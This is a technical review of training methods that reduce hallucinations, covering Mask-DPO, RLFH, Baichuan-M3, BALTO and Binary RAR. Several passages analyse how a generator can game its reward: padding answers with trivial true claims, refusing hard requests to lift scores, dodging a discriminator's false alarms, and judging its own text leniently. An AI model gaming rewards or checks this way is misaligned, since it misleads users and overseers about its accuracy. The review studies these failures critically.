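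The masked loss doesn't require whole sentences, since the same sums could run over tokens. Gu and colleagues expected finer labels to work better but knew of no annotator that could supply them. Min and colleagues have since built one in TokenHD, mainly for mathematics. Li and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning, penalising only the wrong words works better than penalising the whole claim. Finer labels are also harder to get right. According to *SOPO* (2026), a discriminator that marks spans often has the most persistent difficulty with answers that contain exactly one wrong span, because it also flags correct text. The Lovelace sentence is a case of this kind.

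### Preference training since Mask-DPO

Many newer methods treat the tokens of an answer differently without checking any facts. *TD-DPO* (2026) lists ten that refine DPO in this way. *GAW-PO* (2026) uses a soft mask, giving each token of the rejected answer a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is low where penalising the token would probably interfere with the preferred behaviour. In *TLRS-DPO*, Ji and Wan (2026) add an extra penalty on tokens of the rejected answer that the generator has come to favour unusually strongly compared with the reference model. They report gains in instruction following, safety and mathematics. The rule is risky for factual errors because it could also penalise a correct date that the generator has grown more confident about.

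Gu and colleagues' comparison suggests that training at the token level isn't enough by itself. SePO, which trains only on tokens that a separate model rates as important, scored 58.45% on the ANAH test, ten points below DPO trained on whole answers. Gu and colleagues suspect that the separate model was unsuited to the task.

Developers can also avoid penalising true sentences by choosing the pairs carefully. *HII-DPO* (2026), a method for models that describe images, uses pairs of answers that begin identically and then differ in one sentence, which is accurate in the preferred answer and mentions a non-existent object in the rejected one. The shared beginning cancels in the loss, so it needs no mask.

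Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, return to one true-or-false label per answer, partly because fine-grained labels are expensive. Their method, F-DPO, uses general preference data, in which the preferred answer is sometimes the less accurate one. It reverses the preference in those pairs and gives extra weight to pairs in which only one answer is factual. DPO on the original preferences increased the rate of hallucinated answers in five of seven models. F-DPO reduced it in six, with the largest drop in Qwen3-8B, from 42.4% to 8.4%. However, GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, a weakness shared by Mask-DPO's main test.

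Independent tests have been less encouraging. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reproduced five methods, though not Mask-DPO. The closest to it is FactAlign, which also trains on sentence labels but marks answers as good or bad instead of pairing them. The model released by FactAlign's developers produced 6% more supported claims and 19% fewer unsupported ones than the model they started from. But when Amatya and colleagues applied FactAlign to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model used for Mask-DPO, 34.3% of the claims in its biographies were supported, compared with 35.1% before this training. They used less training than FactAlign's developers, so this result may understate what the method can do.

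The choice of grader affected the scores more than the choice of method. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty points for the methods that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. The two-point gain from masking under FactScore could therefore change with another source of evidence.

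## RLFH: a model rewarded by its own fact-checking

Mask-DPO trains on answers that the generator wrote before training began, so the labels describe its old mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes new answers as it changes, so the labels stay current, but a discriminator has to check thousands of answers during training. RLFH (Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination) has the generator check its own answers, whereas an earlier method relied on people to find the errors.

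### Human labels for parts of an answer

In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the generator trains to raise the predicted reward. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked people to mark errors instead. Annotators read each answer next to its source passages, marked irrelevant or repetitive text and facts that were wrong or unsupported by the passages, and noted missing information.

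Wu and colleagues judged factual errors by the sentence because annotators rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on which sentence contained it. They trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. The factuality model gives +1 to a sentence it classifies as correct and −1 to one it classifies as incorrect, and this reward is applied at the sentence's last token.

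The training algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), then spreads the reward to earlier tokens. It uses a value model, which forecasts at each position $t$ how much reward is still to come. If $V_t$ is that forecast and $r_t$ is the reward placed on token $t$, the advantage is

$$A_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} \lambda^{t'-t}\,\delta_{t'}, \qquad \delta_{t'} = r_{t'} + V_{t'+1} - V_{t'}$$

leaving out a discount factor that is usually close to 1. The term $\delta_{t'}$ measures how much better or worse things turned out at a token than the forecast. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the value in RLFH, a token ten places before an unexpected penalty receives about 60% of it. If the value model learns to recognise errors, its forecast already drops at the wrong word, and much of the penalty moves there from the end of the sentence.

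The generator was T5-large, a small model even in 2023. The factuality reward model accepted 74.9% of the generator's sentences before reinforcement learning, 78.1% after training on whole-answer preferences and 81.6% after training on the finer rewards. The last figure overstates the improvement, because the generator was trained on that same reward model. But human annotators also found fewer factual errors with the finer rewards. Overall, they rated answers from this training better than those from preference training in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5% and tied in the rest.

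One reason for the difference may be that whole answers are hard to compare. The preference reward model correctly predicted people's choices only 57.2% of the time, while the factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly. Marking errors took annotators no longer than comparing answers, about six minutes per question.

The rewards also limited each other's side effects. Without the relevance reward, the generator copied long stretches of the passages, and its answers became about three quarters longer. Its answers were shorter and contained more made-up content without the factuality reward.

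### How RLFH turns verdicts into rewards

Wu and colleagues left open whether a language model could replace the annotators. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, gave the work to the model in training:

1. The generator answers a question.
2. The same model, under a different prompt, splits the answer into sentences and each sentence into claims.
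3. A search program retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim, and the model compares the claim with them. Its verdict is correct, hedged correct, vague, hedged wrong or wrong. "Vague" means that the passages don't settle the matter.
4. The model rates how informative each claim is, from 1 for useless to 5 for a claim that answers the question.
5. A program finds each claim in the answer and places a reward on its last token.
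6. PPO updates the generator, which then judges the next batch of answers with its new weights.

The program in step 5 finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of characters that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The claim "Ada Lovelace was born in 1816" therefore matches the earlier example sentence, "Ada Lovelace was born in London in 1816 and married William King in 1835", despite the words in between, whereas TokenHD's exact matching would have needed a rewrite.

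Each claim earns a truthfulness reward, and each sentence earns an informativeness reward for all its claims together:

$$r_{\text{truth}} = \alpha\, f(\text{verdict})\,\big|g(\text{rating})\big|$$

$$r_{\text{info}} = \beta \log\Big(\mu + \max\big(\epsilon,\ \textstyle\sum_i g(\text{rating}_i)\big)\Big)$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, $f$ is 0.2 for a correct claim, −1.8 for a vague one and −2.2 for a wrong one. Hedging changes these values only slightly, and the published prompt doesn't include the two hedged verdicts. The function $g$ ranges from 1.2 for the highest rating to −0.1 for the lowest. The constants are $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 1.2$, $\mu = 1$ and $\epsilon = -0.9$, which keeps the logarithm defined.

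Suppose a user asks when Ada Lovelace was born, and the generator writes the example sentence:

| Claim | Verdict | Rating | Truthfulness reward | Placed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in London | correct | 3 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | London |
| She was born in 1816 | wrong | 5 | −2.2 × 1.2 = −2.64 | 1816 |
| She married William King in 1835 | correct | 2 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 1835 |

The informativeness reward is $1.2\log(1 + 2.6)$, or 1.54, so the sentence's total reward is −0.82. The total would have been 2.06 with the right year and 1.33 with no year. Stating a year therefore increases the expected reward only if the generator is right at least 75% of the time.

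The informativeness term prevents the generator from refusing most questions or answering in as few words as possible. With the truthfulness reward alone, the year would be worth stating only with at least 92% confidence. The logarithm also discourages padding, because each further claim in a sentence adds less reward than the one before.

The reward values still favour caution. The penalty for a wrong claim is eleven times the reward for an equally informative correct one. The reward for correct claims is fixed, a kind of positive reward that Li and colleagues later found to underperform. A true claim that Wikipedia doesn't cover receives nearly the same penalty as a false one. A refusal contains no claims, so by these formulas it scores zero, which is better than a probable negative score.

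### Better answers and more refusals

Wen and colleagues trained on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA and tested on new HotpotQA questions, on questions from another set, SQuADv2, and on requests for biographies. The score is FactScore, the share of claims that are correct. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, before and after training:

| | HotpotQA | SQuADv2 | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.652 → 0.714 | 0.777 → 0.786 | 0.487 → 0.558 |
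| Correct claims per answer | 4.6 → 6.2 | 22.8 → 21.2 | 17.6 → 17.3 |
| Wrong claims per answer | 2.4 → 2.1 | 6.0 → 5.3 | 12.5 → 11.0 |
| Requests answered (%) | 98.8 → 100 | 98.4 → 99.5 | 84.1 → 79.1 |

The average score rose from 0.639 to 0.686, compared with 0.645 for FactTune's preference training on the same model. The gain on SQuADv2 is too small to mean much with 191 questions. The generator's improvement on biographies is more interesting because it had trained only on questions and answers. The generator also kept nearly all its correct claims, whereas Mask-DPO lost over a quarter of them.

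Some of the improvement on biographies could come from declining the hardest requests, since FactScore counts only the biographies that the model writes. Even if every biography that Llama newly declined would have contained no correct claims, dropping them would have raised its score only from 0.487 to 0.518, less than half of the actual gain. Under the same assumption, declining more requests could account for all of Qwen2.5-7B's gain, from 0.467 to 0.523, because the share of biographies it agreed to write fell from 73% to 59%.

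The grader was Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model than the judges used in training. Its scores on answers from three older systems had correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 with human scores.

### Where the reward goes and who decides it

To test whether rewarding claims separately helps, Wen and colleagues kept the verdicts but added up the rewards for each sentence or for the whole answer.

| Reward placed on | Average score, Llama-3.1-8B | Average score, Qwen2.5-7B |
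|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| The end of the answer | 0.647 | 0.651 |
| The end of each sentence | 0.669 | 0.655 |
| The end of each claim | 0.686 | 0.668 |

This comparison isolates the effect of the reward's position fairly well, because the total reward for an answer stays the same. Llama also wrote more correct claims on HotpotQA with claim-level rewards than with answer-level rewards, 6.2 against 3.6. Qwen's results are less clear, because it made fewer claims and refused more biographies each time the rewards became finer.

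*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) found that a single yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer, checked against retrieved evidence, worked better than dense rewards such as VeriScore, which grades an answer by how many of its claims the evidence supports. This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' result, but it concerns how to score a whole answer, while their experiment tested where to put the score.

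They also tried other judges:

| Judge | Average score, Llama | Correct claims per biography, Llama | Average score, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.663 | 5.7 | 0.643 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, frozen | 0.679 | 6.8 | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, frozen | 0.675 | 15.1 | 0.666 |
| The generator itself, as it changes | 0.686 | 17.3 | 0.668 |

For Qwen, judging with its current weights was no better than judging with a frozen copy. For Llama it was slightly better, but without repeated runs it's hard to tell whether the 0.011 difference matters. The larger difference is in length. When trained with two of the outside judges, Llama wrote biographies with about a third as many correct claims. The researchers set the reward values separately for Llama and Qwen, and values that suit one judge may make another too strict.

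The main advantage of self-judging is therefore that it takes little compute. RLFH needs one answer per question and no second language model as judge, and a training run took under an hour and a half on 16 GPUs.

### Whether a model can check its own text

None of these scores measures how often the judge was right. Wen and colleagues warn that a model could write errors and then approve them, and other research gives some reason to worry about this.

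Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had models answer each question several times and then choose the best answer. If a model can recognise its good answers, its choice should beat a random one. Across 14 models and four kinds of task, the model's choice did so by a statistically significant margin in only two cases. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a close relative of one of RLFH's generators, scored 48.7% on trivia questions with a random choice and 49.3% with its own. On school mathematics, the largest Llama 2 chat model scored 42.5% with a random choice and 36.6% with its own.

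The test is hard. The models sampled only high-probability answers, which probably had few clear differences between them. They did better when the researchers made the wrong answers more obviously wrong. The strongest models, such as GPT-4-turbo, usually gained a little from choosing among the answers. All the models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may well do better.

A stronger reply is that RLFH's judge has documents that the writer lacked, and Jiang and colleagues set aside cases with outside feedback. Comparing "born in 1816" with a passage that gives 1815 is a reading task, which a model can do without having known the date. In the example that Wen and colleagues give the judge, the materials even include the reference answer to the question. The reward therefore depends largely on outside knowledge, and "self-alignment" means only that the model does the reading itself.

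Even with the documents, the search may miss the right passage, and the model may judge its own text leniently, as Qwen2.5-7B did in the knowledge-graph test described above. PPO trains only on the answer's tokens, so it doesn't directly reward lenient verdicts. But the same weights produce the verdicts, so the verdicts could become more lenient as a side effect.

Other researchers train a model to agree with its own judgement without documents. In July 2026 Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, studied the generator-validator gap, in which a model gives high probability to an answer that it rejects when asked whether the answer is correct. Part of the gap is only apparent. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both be correct, but a generator will favour the common phrase. The researchers therefore correct the generator's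 score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x')$$

where $x'$ asks for a wrong answer to the same question. A common phrase is likely under both prompts, so its frequency roughly cancels. A cheaper version subtracts the answer's log-probability without any prompt.

The model judges two answers to the same prompt, and their method, FLORA, treats the higher-rated one as $y^+$ and the other as $y^-$. It minimises $-\log\sigma(s(y^+) - s(y^-))$, which resembles DPO with the frequency correction in place of the reference model. Further loss terms use answers with known labels, so the training doesn't rely on self-judgement alone.

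On a task about naming members of a category, Gemma-2-9b's raw probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.669. The correction alone raised this to 0.812, and training raised it to 0.925, compared with 0.916 for an earlier method, RankAlign. Rodriguez and colleagues chose tasks on which the model judged better than it generated, and they measured how it ranked a fixed set of answers. They don't show that the answers it would write improved.

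*Do I Really Know?* (2026) comes closer to testing this. Its training examples contain an answer, a follow-up question that probes it, a judgement of whether the two replies agree, and a decision to answer or abstain. The loss excludes false answers but includes the checks that follow them, much like the change suggested above for Self-RAG. Hallucination rates fell by 9.7% to 53.3% across the models tested, while recall fell by 0.4% to 5.7%. Agreement is an imperfect substitute for evidence, because a model that has firmly learned a wrong date will give it both times. RLFR takes the judgement from the model's activations instead of its replies.

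### Per-claim verdicts in released models

Companies also check individual claims to compare their models. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of the claims from GPT-5's thinking version are incorrect, compared with 12.7% for the older o3. At least one major incorrect claim appears in 4.8% of the thinking version's answers and 22.0% of o3's. These figures come from an evaluation and don't show whether OpenAI trained on such verdicts.

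*Baichuan-M3* (2026), the technical report of a medical model with public weights, does describe such training. An 8-billion-parameter model splits each answer into claims, and a search agent labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain using medical sources. A program groups claims that mean the same thing and computes

$$R_{\text{fact}} = -\frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda(R_{\text{task}})\,R_{\text{fact}}$$

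where $z_k$ is 1 for a refuted or uncertain claim and 0 for a supported one. The weight $w_k$ measures how closely the claim resembles a sentence in the answer. $R_{\text{task}}$, between 0 and 1, scores the answer against a list of medical criteria.

The factor $\lambda$ is meant to stop the model from becoming too cautious before it has learned to give useful answers. It is below 0.01 when the task reward is 0.75, 0.5 at 0.85, and above 0.99 at 0.95. Grouping the claims stops the model from diluting its errors by rephrasing true statements, but not by adding new true trivia. *G-CARL* (2026), a research method for explaining medical reports to patients, handles brevity differently, by rewarding the harmonic mean of the share of claims that are valid and the number of valid claims relative to a target. An answer with few claims therefore scores low even if all of them are valid.

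Baichuan gives the whole answer a single reward, so a refuted claim lowers the reward for every token. This is a little surprising, because the same developers penalise individual turns when they train the model to interview patients, arguing that a reward for the whole conversation punishes valid reasoning along with the flaws.

Checking claims by live search during training would have been too slow, so the system reuses earlier verdicts for claims with the same meaning. This cut the number of searches by about 85%. The developers acknowledge that the system can mistake claims with slightly different doses for the same claim, which is a worrying error in a medical model.

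| | HealthBench score | Refuted claims (%) | Uncertain claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the factuality reward | 66.2 | 4.68 | 3.64 |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45 | 2.07 |
| GPT-5.2 (high effort) | 63.3 | 2.37 | 2.78 |

The reward nearly halved the errors and slightly lowered the score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. A more careful version of the same checking system measured the errors, so it may make some of the same mistakes as the original. This version used GPT-5 to extract the claims and did not reuse old verdicts. In a separate experiment, a fixed penalty reduced errors about as much but lowered the HealthBench score more.

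Baichuan's developers also compared the model's claims with what it appeared to believe when questioned separately. After the training, 44.9% of its refuted claims matched these apparent beliefs, a higher share than before. They conclude that the training mainly taught the model to stay within what it knows, and that the remaining errors are mostly honest. The increase supports the first conclusion, but fewer than half of the remaining errors are clearly honest.

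## BALTO: token rewards compared with one verdict per answer

BALTO (Balanced Token-Level Policy Optimization) penalises only the words that make a claim false, whereas RLFH rewards each claim separately and Baichuan-M3 gives the whole answer one reward. Li and colleagues, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tencent and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), released BALTO in June 2026 for generators that answer from supplied documents. They also trained the same generators with one reward per answer, so their experiments test whether finding the exact words is worth the effort. Other researchers argue that it isn't, because a single yes-or-no verdict is simpler and gives the generator fewer ways to exploit the reward.

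### Few wrong words, many faulty answers

In a pilot study, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write eight answers to each question in FinLLM-Eval, a set of financial questions that depend on figures in the documents. On average, 2.77% of the tokens in an answer were wrong (median 1.87%). Yet 94.7% of the groups of eight contained at least one faulty answer, and 76.6% of hallucinations came from groups with at least five faulty answers.

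A yes-or-no reward works badly for this pattern. If seven of the eight answers are faulty, GRPO gives the flawless answer an advantage of 2.65 and each faulty one −0.38, whether it has one wrong figure or twenty.

### From a claim to the wrong word

The discriminator is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a larger language model than the generators it checks. Given a single prompt, it lists every factual statement in the answer, looks for the matching sentence in the documents and gives a verdict. A statement counts as wrong if the documents contradict it or don't contain it. For each wrong statement, the discriminator also copies the shortest piece of the answer that contains the error. In "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", for instance, it would copy only "11.4%".

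A program then searches the answer for the copied words. If it finds no exact match, it tries again while ignoring formatting marks, then spaces, then punctuation as well. Every token that overlaps the match counts as wrong. If the discriminator can't isolate the error, the whole claim counts as wrong.

Finding the words takes little extra time because the discriminator has already identified what is wrong with the claim. In a small test, this step added 3% to the checking time, or roughly 1% to the time for a training step.

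### How the credit balances

BALTO doesn't compare the answers in a group with each other. It sets the advantage of each token from the labels alone:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the token is wrong} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if it is supported} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $N^-$ is the number of wrong tokens in the answer and $N^+$ is the number of supported ones. The sentence about Ada Lovelace has one wrong word and eleven supported ones. The table compares BALTO's advantages with those from the earlier GRPO example, in which half the group gave the wrong year.

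| Words | GRPO, each word | BALTO, each word |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace was born in London | −1 | 1/11 |
| in | −1 | 0 |
| 1816 | −1 | −1 |
| and | −1 | 0 |
| married William King in 1835 | −1 | 1/11 |
| Sum over the sentence | −14 | 0 |

The sum is zero because the supported words together gain as much as the wrong word loses. This is meant to remove two unwanted incentives. If training only penalised errors, the generator could avoid penalties by making fewer claims. If it gave every supported token a fixed reward, as RLFH does for claims, the generator could increase its reward by adding safe but pointless facts. Under BALTO, another supported word in the Lovelace sentence would reduce each supported word's share from 1/11 to 1/12 without increasing their total gain. An answer with no errors gets no advantage, so padding it isn't rewarded.

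A generator's probabilities add up to 1 separately at each position, so BALTO only loosely does what Li and colleagues describe, which is to move probability from unsupported content to supported content. Making "1816" less likely makes other words more likely in the same place, including the correct "1815" but also "1817", and rewarding "London" doesn't help the generator choose between them. GRPO rewards the right year more directly, since all four answers with "1815" get +1. BALTO gives those flawless answers no reward, and rewards "1815" only in answers that contain a mistake somewhere else.

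### When the updates are less noisy

Each reinforcement learning update relies on a small sample of answers, so chance affects its direction. Li and colleagues prove that BALTO reduces one part of this noise when wrong tokens are few. For answers of $T$ tokens, they show that

$$V_{\text{GRPO}} \ge T\sigma^2, \qquad V_{\text{BALTO}} \le 4\,\mathbb{E}\big[(N^-)^2\big]\,\sigma^2$$

where $V$ is the variance of the gradient summed over an answer and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single token's gradient. GRPO's bound grows with length because every token contributes. In BALTO the wrong tokens have a total weight of $N^-$ and the supported tokens have the same, so the weights add up to $2N^-$ in size. Even if all the gradients varied together, the variance couldn't exceed the square of that total, times $\sigma^2$.

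The proof makes two assumptions about answers with the same reward and labels:

- The gradients of all tokens have the same covariance matrix, and any two tokens may be correlated.
- The average correlation over all pairs of tokens isn't negative.

The first assumption is doubtful. A token's gradient is close to zero when the generator was nearly certain of that token, and a generator is probably less certain of the tokens it gets wrong. Wrong tokens would then have larger gradients than most others, and BALTO also gives them the largest weights.

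The theorem guarantees lower variance when $4\,\mathbb{E}[(N^-)^2] < T$. The Lovelace sentence meets this condition, since 4 is less than 14. But the condition depends on the number of wrong tokens, not just their share. If 2.77% of the tokens were wrong in every answer, it would hold only for answers of up to about 325 tokens. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small share of errors isn't enough by itself, and that the theorem leaves out clipping, division by length, and the variation between answers with different labels.

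According to a second theorem, GRPO's penalty for a rare faulty answer grows without limit as the share of flawless answers approaches 100%, whereas BALTO's advantages stay between −1 and 1. The contrast is smaller in practice. With eight answers per group, GRPO's largest penalty is 2.65, and BALTO's advantages can exceed 1 if an answer has more wrong tokens than supported ones. For example, if an answer has ten wrong tokens and two supported ones, each supported token gets an advantage of 5.

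During training on RAGTruth, BALTO's gradients had an average size of 0.020, compared with 0.145 to 0.214 for the baselines. Small gradients are expected because most of BALTO's weights are zero or close to zero. The smaller gradients alone don't show that its updates point in a better direction.

### Results on three datasets

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on RAGTruth, FinLLM-Eval and ConFiQA, whose documents contain deliberate falsehoods that the generator is supposed to follow. They report three scores:

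- **Faithfulness** is the share of answers in which the discriminator finds no wrong claim.
- **Informativeness** is the share of answers with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer to the same question.
- **Q-Score** is the product of the two.

The baselines include GRPO with a yes-or-no reward, GRPO with the share of correct claims as the reward, and FSPO, which adjusts an answer-level advantage token by token. Each cell lists faithfulness, informativeness and Q-Score, in that order, as percentages.

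| Training | RAGTruth | ConFiQA | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B**, untrained | 40.4 / 100 / 40.4 | 68.2 / 100 / 68.2 | 34.6 / 100 / 34.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.2 / 66.7 / 37.5 | 71.2 / 68.0 / 48.4 | 48.1 / 70.7 / 34.0 |
| DPO | 52.4 / 11.6 / 6.1 | 72.8 / 84.0 / 61.2 | 41.4 / 60.2 / 24.9 |
| GRPO, yes or no | 89.8 / 55.6 / 49.9 | 92.8 / 93.5 / 86.8 | 90.2 / 39.1 / 35.3 |
| GRPO, share correct | 92.0 / 73.8 / 67.9 | 94.5 / 95.2 / 90.0 | 91.7 / 51.1 / 46.9 |
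| FSPO | 73.1 / 84.9 / 62.1 | 94.8 / 97.3 / 92.2 | 59.4 / 82.0 / 48.7 |
| BALTO | 98.4 / 71.1 / 70.0 | 97.5 / 96.2 / 93.8 | 92.5 / 57.9 / 53.6 |
| **Qwen3-4B**, untrained | 62.2 / 100 / 62.2 | 80.3 / 100 / 80.3 | 57.1 / 100 / 57.1 |
| GRPO, yes or no | 89.8 / 21.3 / 19.1 | 97.8 / 96.3 / 94.2 | 82.0 / 23.3 / 19.1 |
| GRPO, share correct | 93.1 / 50.9 / 47.4 | 88.0 / 92.8 / 81.7 | 78.2 / 43.6 / 34.1 |
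| FSPO | 87.3 / 57.3 / 50.0 | 95.8 / 98.5 / 94.4 | 77.4 / 42.9 / 33.2 |
| BALTO | 94.0 / 56.7 / 53.3 | 99.0 / 96.2 / 95.2 | 88.7 / 42.1 / 37.3 |

BALTO has the highest faithfulness in all six settings and the best Q-Score of any trained model. Its faithfulness lead over the best baseline is sometimes small, for example 0.8 points on FinLLM-Eval with the larger model. On two of the three datasets, however, the untrained 4B model has a higher Q-Score than any trained version, including BALTO. It scores 62.2 on RAGTruth, compared with 53.3 for BALTO, and 57.1 on FinLLM-Eval, compared with 37.3.

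Part of this gap arises because the informativeness measure counts wrong claims as well as correct ones. If the untrained model's answer contains ten claims, two of them wrong, and the trained model's answer contains only the eight correct ones, the new answer scores zero for informativeness. But removing wrong claims can't explain the whole gap. On FinLLM-Eval, 57.9% of the answers from the 4B model trained with BALTO had fewer claims than the original, and only 42.9% of the originals contained a wrong claim. So in at least 15% of cases, the new answer had fewer claims even though the original had no wrong ones.

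Faithfulness has a different weakness, because the same discriminator supplied the training labels and graded the tests. Three other checks don't depend on it:

- **Preference.** DeepSeek-V3.2 compared pairs of answers from the 8B models. It preferred answers from the yes-or-no baseline to BALTO's in 45.1% of comparisons on RAGTruth and 44.0% on FinLLM-Eval. For the baseline rewarded by share of correct claims, the figure was 37.2% on both. Ties counted as a loss for the baseline, so BALTO's advantage over the yes-or-no version may be very small. On FinLLM-Eval with the 4B model, the share-correct baseline beat BALTO with 57.7%.
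- **Matching the expected answer.** On ConFiQA, an accuracy score rises when the generator gives the document's answer and falls when it gives the real-world one. The 8B model went from 70.6 to 80.2, and the best baseline reached 74.4. The 4B model went only from 36.8 to 38.6. Any score below 50 means that the real-world answer appeared more often than the document's, which is hard to reconcile with 99% faithfulness.
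- **Overlap with reference answers.** On MT-RAG, a set of conversations about documents, ROUGE-L measures how much of the wording matches a reference answer. It rose from 23.6 to 28.4 with BALTO and to 26.3 with the share-correct reward.

Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. On RAGTruth, BALTO reached a Q-Score of 66.8, compared with 63.8 for FSPO, the best baseline. On FinLLM-Eval, it scored 48.4, compared with 47.3 for the best baselines. The evidence that BALTO improves on the baselines is fairly strong for the 8B models and weaker for the 4B model.

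### Changing the credit and the labels

Further experiments with Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval changed one part of the method at a time.

| Version | Faithfulness (%) | Informativeness (%) | Q-Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALTO | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| Penalty on the whole wrong claim | 82.4 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| No reward for supported tokens | 78.2 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| Fixed reward of 0.3 | 40.6 | 62.4 | 25.3 |
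| Fixed reward of 1 | 49.6 | 77.4 | 38.4 |
| Half the balanced reward | 87.5 | 43.4 | 38.0 |
| Twice the balanced reward | 90.2 | 54.1 | 48.8 |
| 20% of wrong tokens missed | 87.5 | 55.7 | 48.7 |
| 20% of supported tokens labelled wrong | 76.5 | 43.4 | 33.2 |

Penalising the whole claim lowers Q-Score by 15 points. Since every version used the same discriminator, this is good evidence that the narrower label helps.

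The results for fixed rewards also fit the theory. If half the tokens in an answer are supported and 2.77% are wrong, the balanced reward is about 0.06 per token. A fixed reward of 0.3 is five times as much, so making more claims raises the total reward more than avoiding errors does, and faithfulness falls to nearly the level of the untrained model. It's less clear why a reward of 1 gives better faithfulness than 0.3, or why halving the balanced reward does so much more harm than doubling it. Multiplying two percentages exaggerates small changes, and repeated runs would show how much of this is due to chance.

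Li and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that labelling correct words as wrong is more harmful than missing errors. That is true when both mistakes happen at the same rate, but mislabelling correct words then affects far more words. If 28 of 1,000 tokens are wrong and 500 are supported, missing 20% of the wrong tokens changes about six labels. Mislabelling 20% of the supported ones changes 100, so 128 tokens are penalised when only 28 should be.

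Surprisingly, training still worked even though most penalties may have fallen on correct words. Faithfulness reached 76.5%, compared with 34.6% for the untrained model. The balanced credit could explain this. In the example, the 400 supported tokens that keep their label get 128/400 each, or 128 in total. Subtracting the 100 penalties on the mislabelled ones leaves 28, the same total that the supported tokens would have received with perfect labels. Random false alarms therefore add noise but do not, overall, train the generator to avoid true statements.

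A real discriminator's mistakes are unlikely to be random. If it regularly rejected correctly rounded figures, for example, the penalties would train the generator not to round. The 20% experiment could therefore understate the harm from a discriminator whose mistakes follow a pattern.

### How reliable the labels are

Human annotators checked the discriminator on 90 answers, 30 from each dataset.

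| Step | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the claims | 98.4 | 88.8 |
| Judging a claim to be wrong | 81.3 | 92.4 |
| Finding the wrong words in a claim correctly judged wrong | 94.6 | 89.8 |

The discriminator's weakest figure is its precision, 81.3%. Nearly one in five of the claims it flags as wrong is supported, and other automatic labellers also tend to flag too much. If falsely flagged claims have as many marked words as correctly flagged ones, about 77% of the penalties fall on words that are really wrong. That is much better than the 22% in the example above from the noise experiment, but the discriminator's mistakes probably follow a pattern.

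False alarms can also raise the faithfulness score on the test, because a generator trained with this discriminator can learn to avoid phrasings that the discriminator wrongly rejects, without making its answers more accurate. The trained 8B model scored 98.4% on RAGTruth, while Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model in general, scored 96.3%. The comparison would be more informative with a grader that was not used in training.

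### The case for one verdict per answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, from October 2025, argues for the opposite approach. Its method, Binary RAR, gives an answer a reward of 1 if a discriminator finds no contradiction with retrieved web pages, and 0 if it finds one. The prompts come from real chatbot conversations. A program collects up to ten web pages for each prompt before training begins. During training, the discriminator, Qwen3-32B, reads the answer and the eight most relevant passages and gives one verdict. It doesn't split the answer into claims, so checking is two to four times as fast as with VeriScore.

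The main argument for a yes-or-no verdict, ahead of speed and simplicity, is that partial credit lets the generator raise its reward without fixing its errors. If the reward is the share of correct claims, an answer with one error in ten claims scores 0.9. Adding ten trivial correct claims raises the score to 0.95, though the error remains. With a yes-or-no verdict, the answer scores 0 until the error is gone.

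The yes-or-no reward also interferes less with what the generator already does well. Binary RAR maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where the KL term measures how far the generator has moved from the original model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. In theory the best solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

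Since $r$ can only be 0 or 1, training multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same amount. If the original model gave a clear answer a higher probability than a clumsy one, and both are accurate, the ratio between them stays the same. A graded reward would favour whichever answer scored slightly higher, even if the difference came from writing style or a checking error.

The experiments used the same two base models as BALTO but gave them no documents to answer from. Lower is better in the first two columns, and higher in the last two. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the model's answers over those of a fixed competitor.

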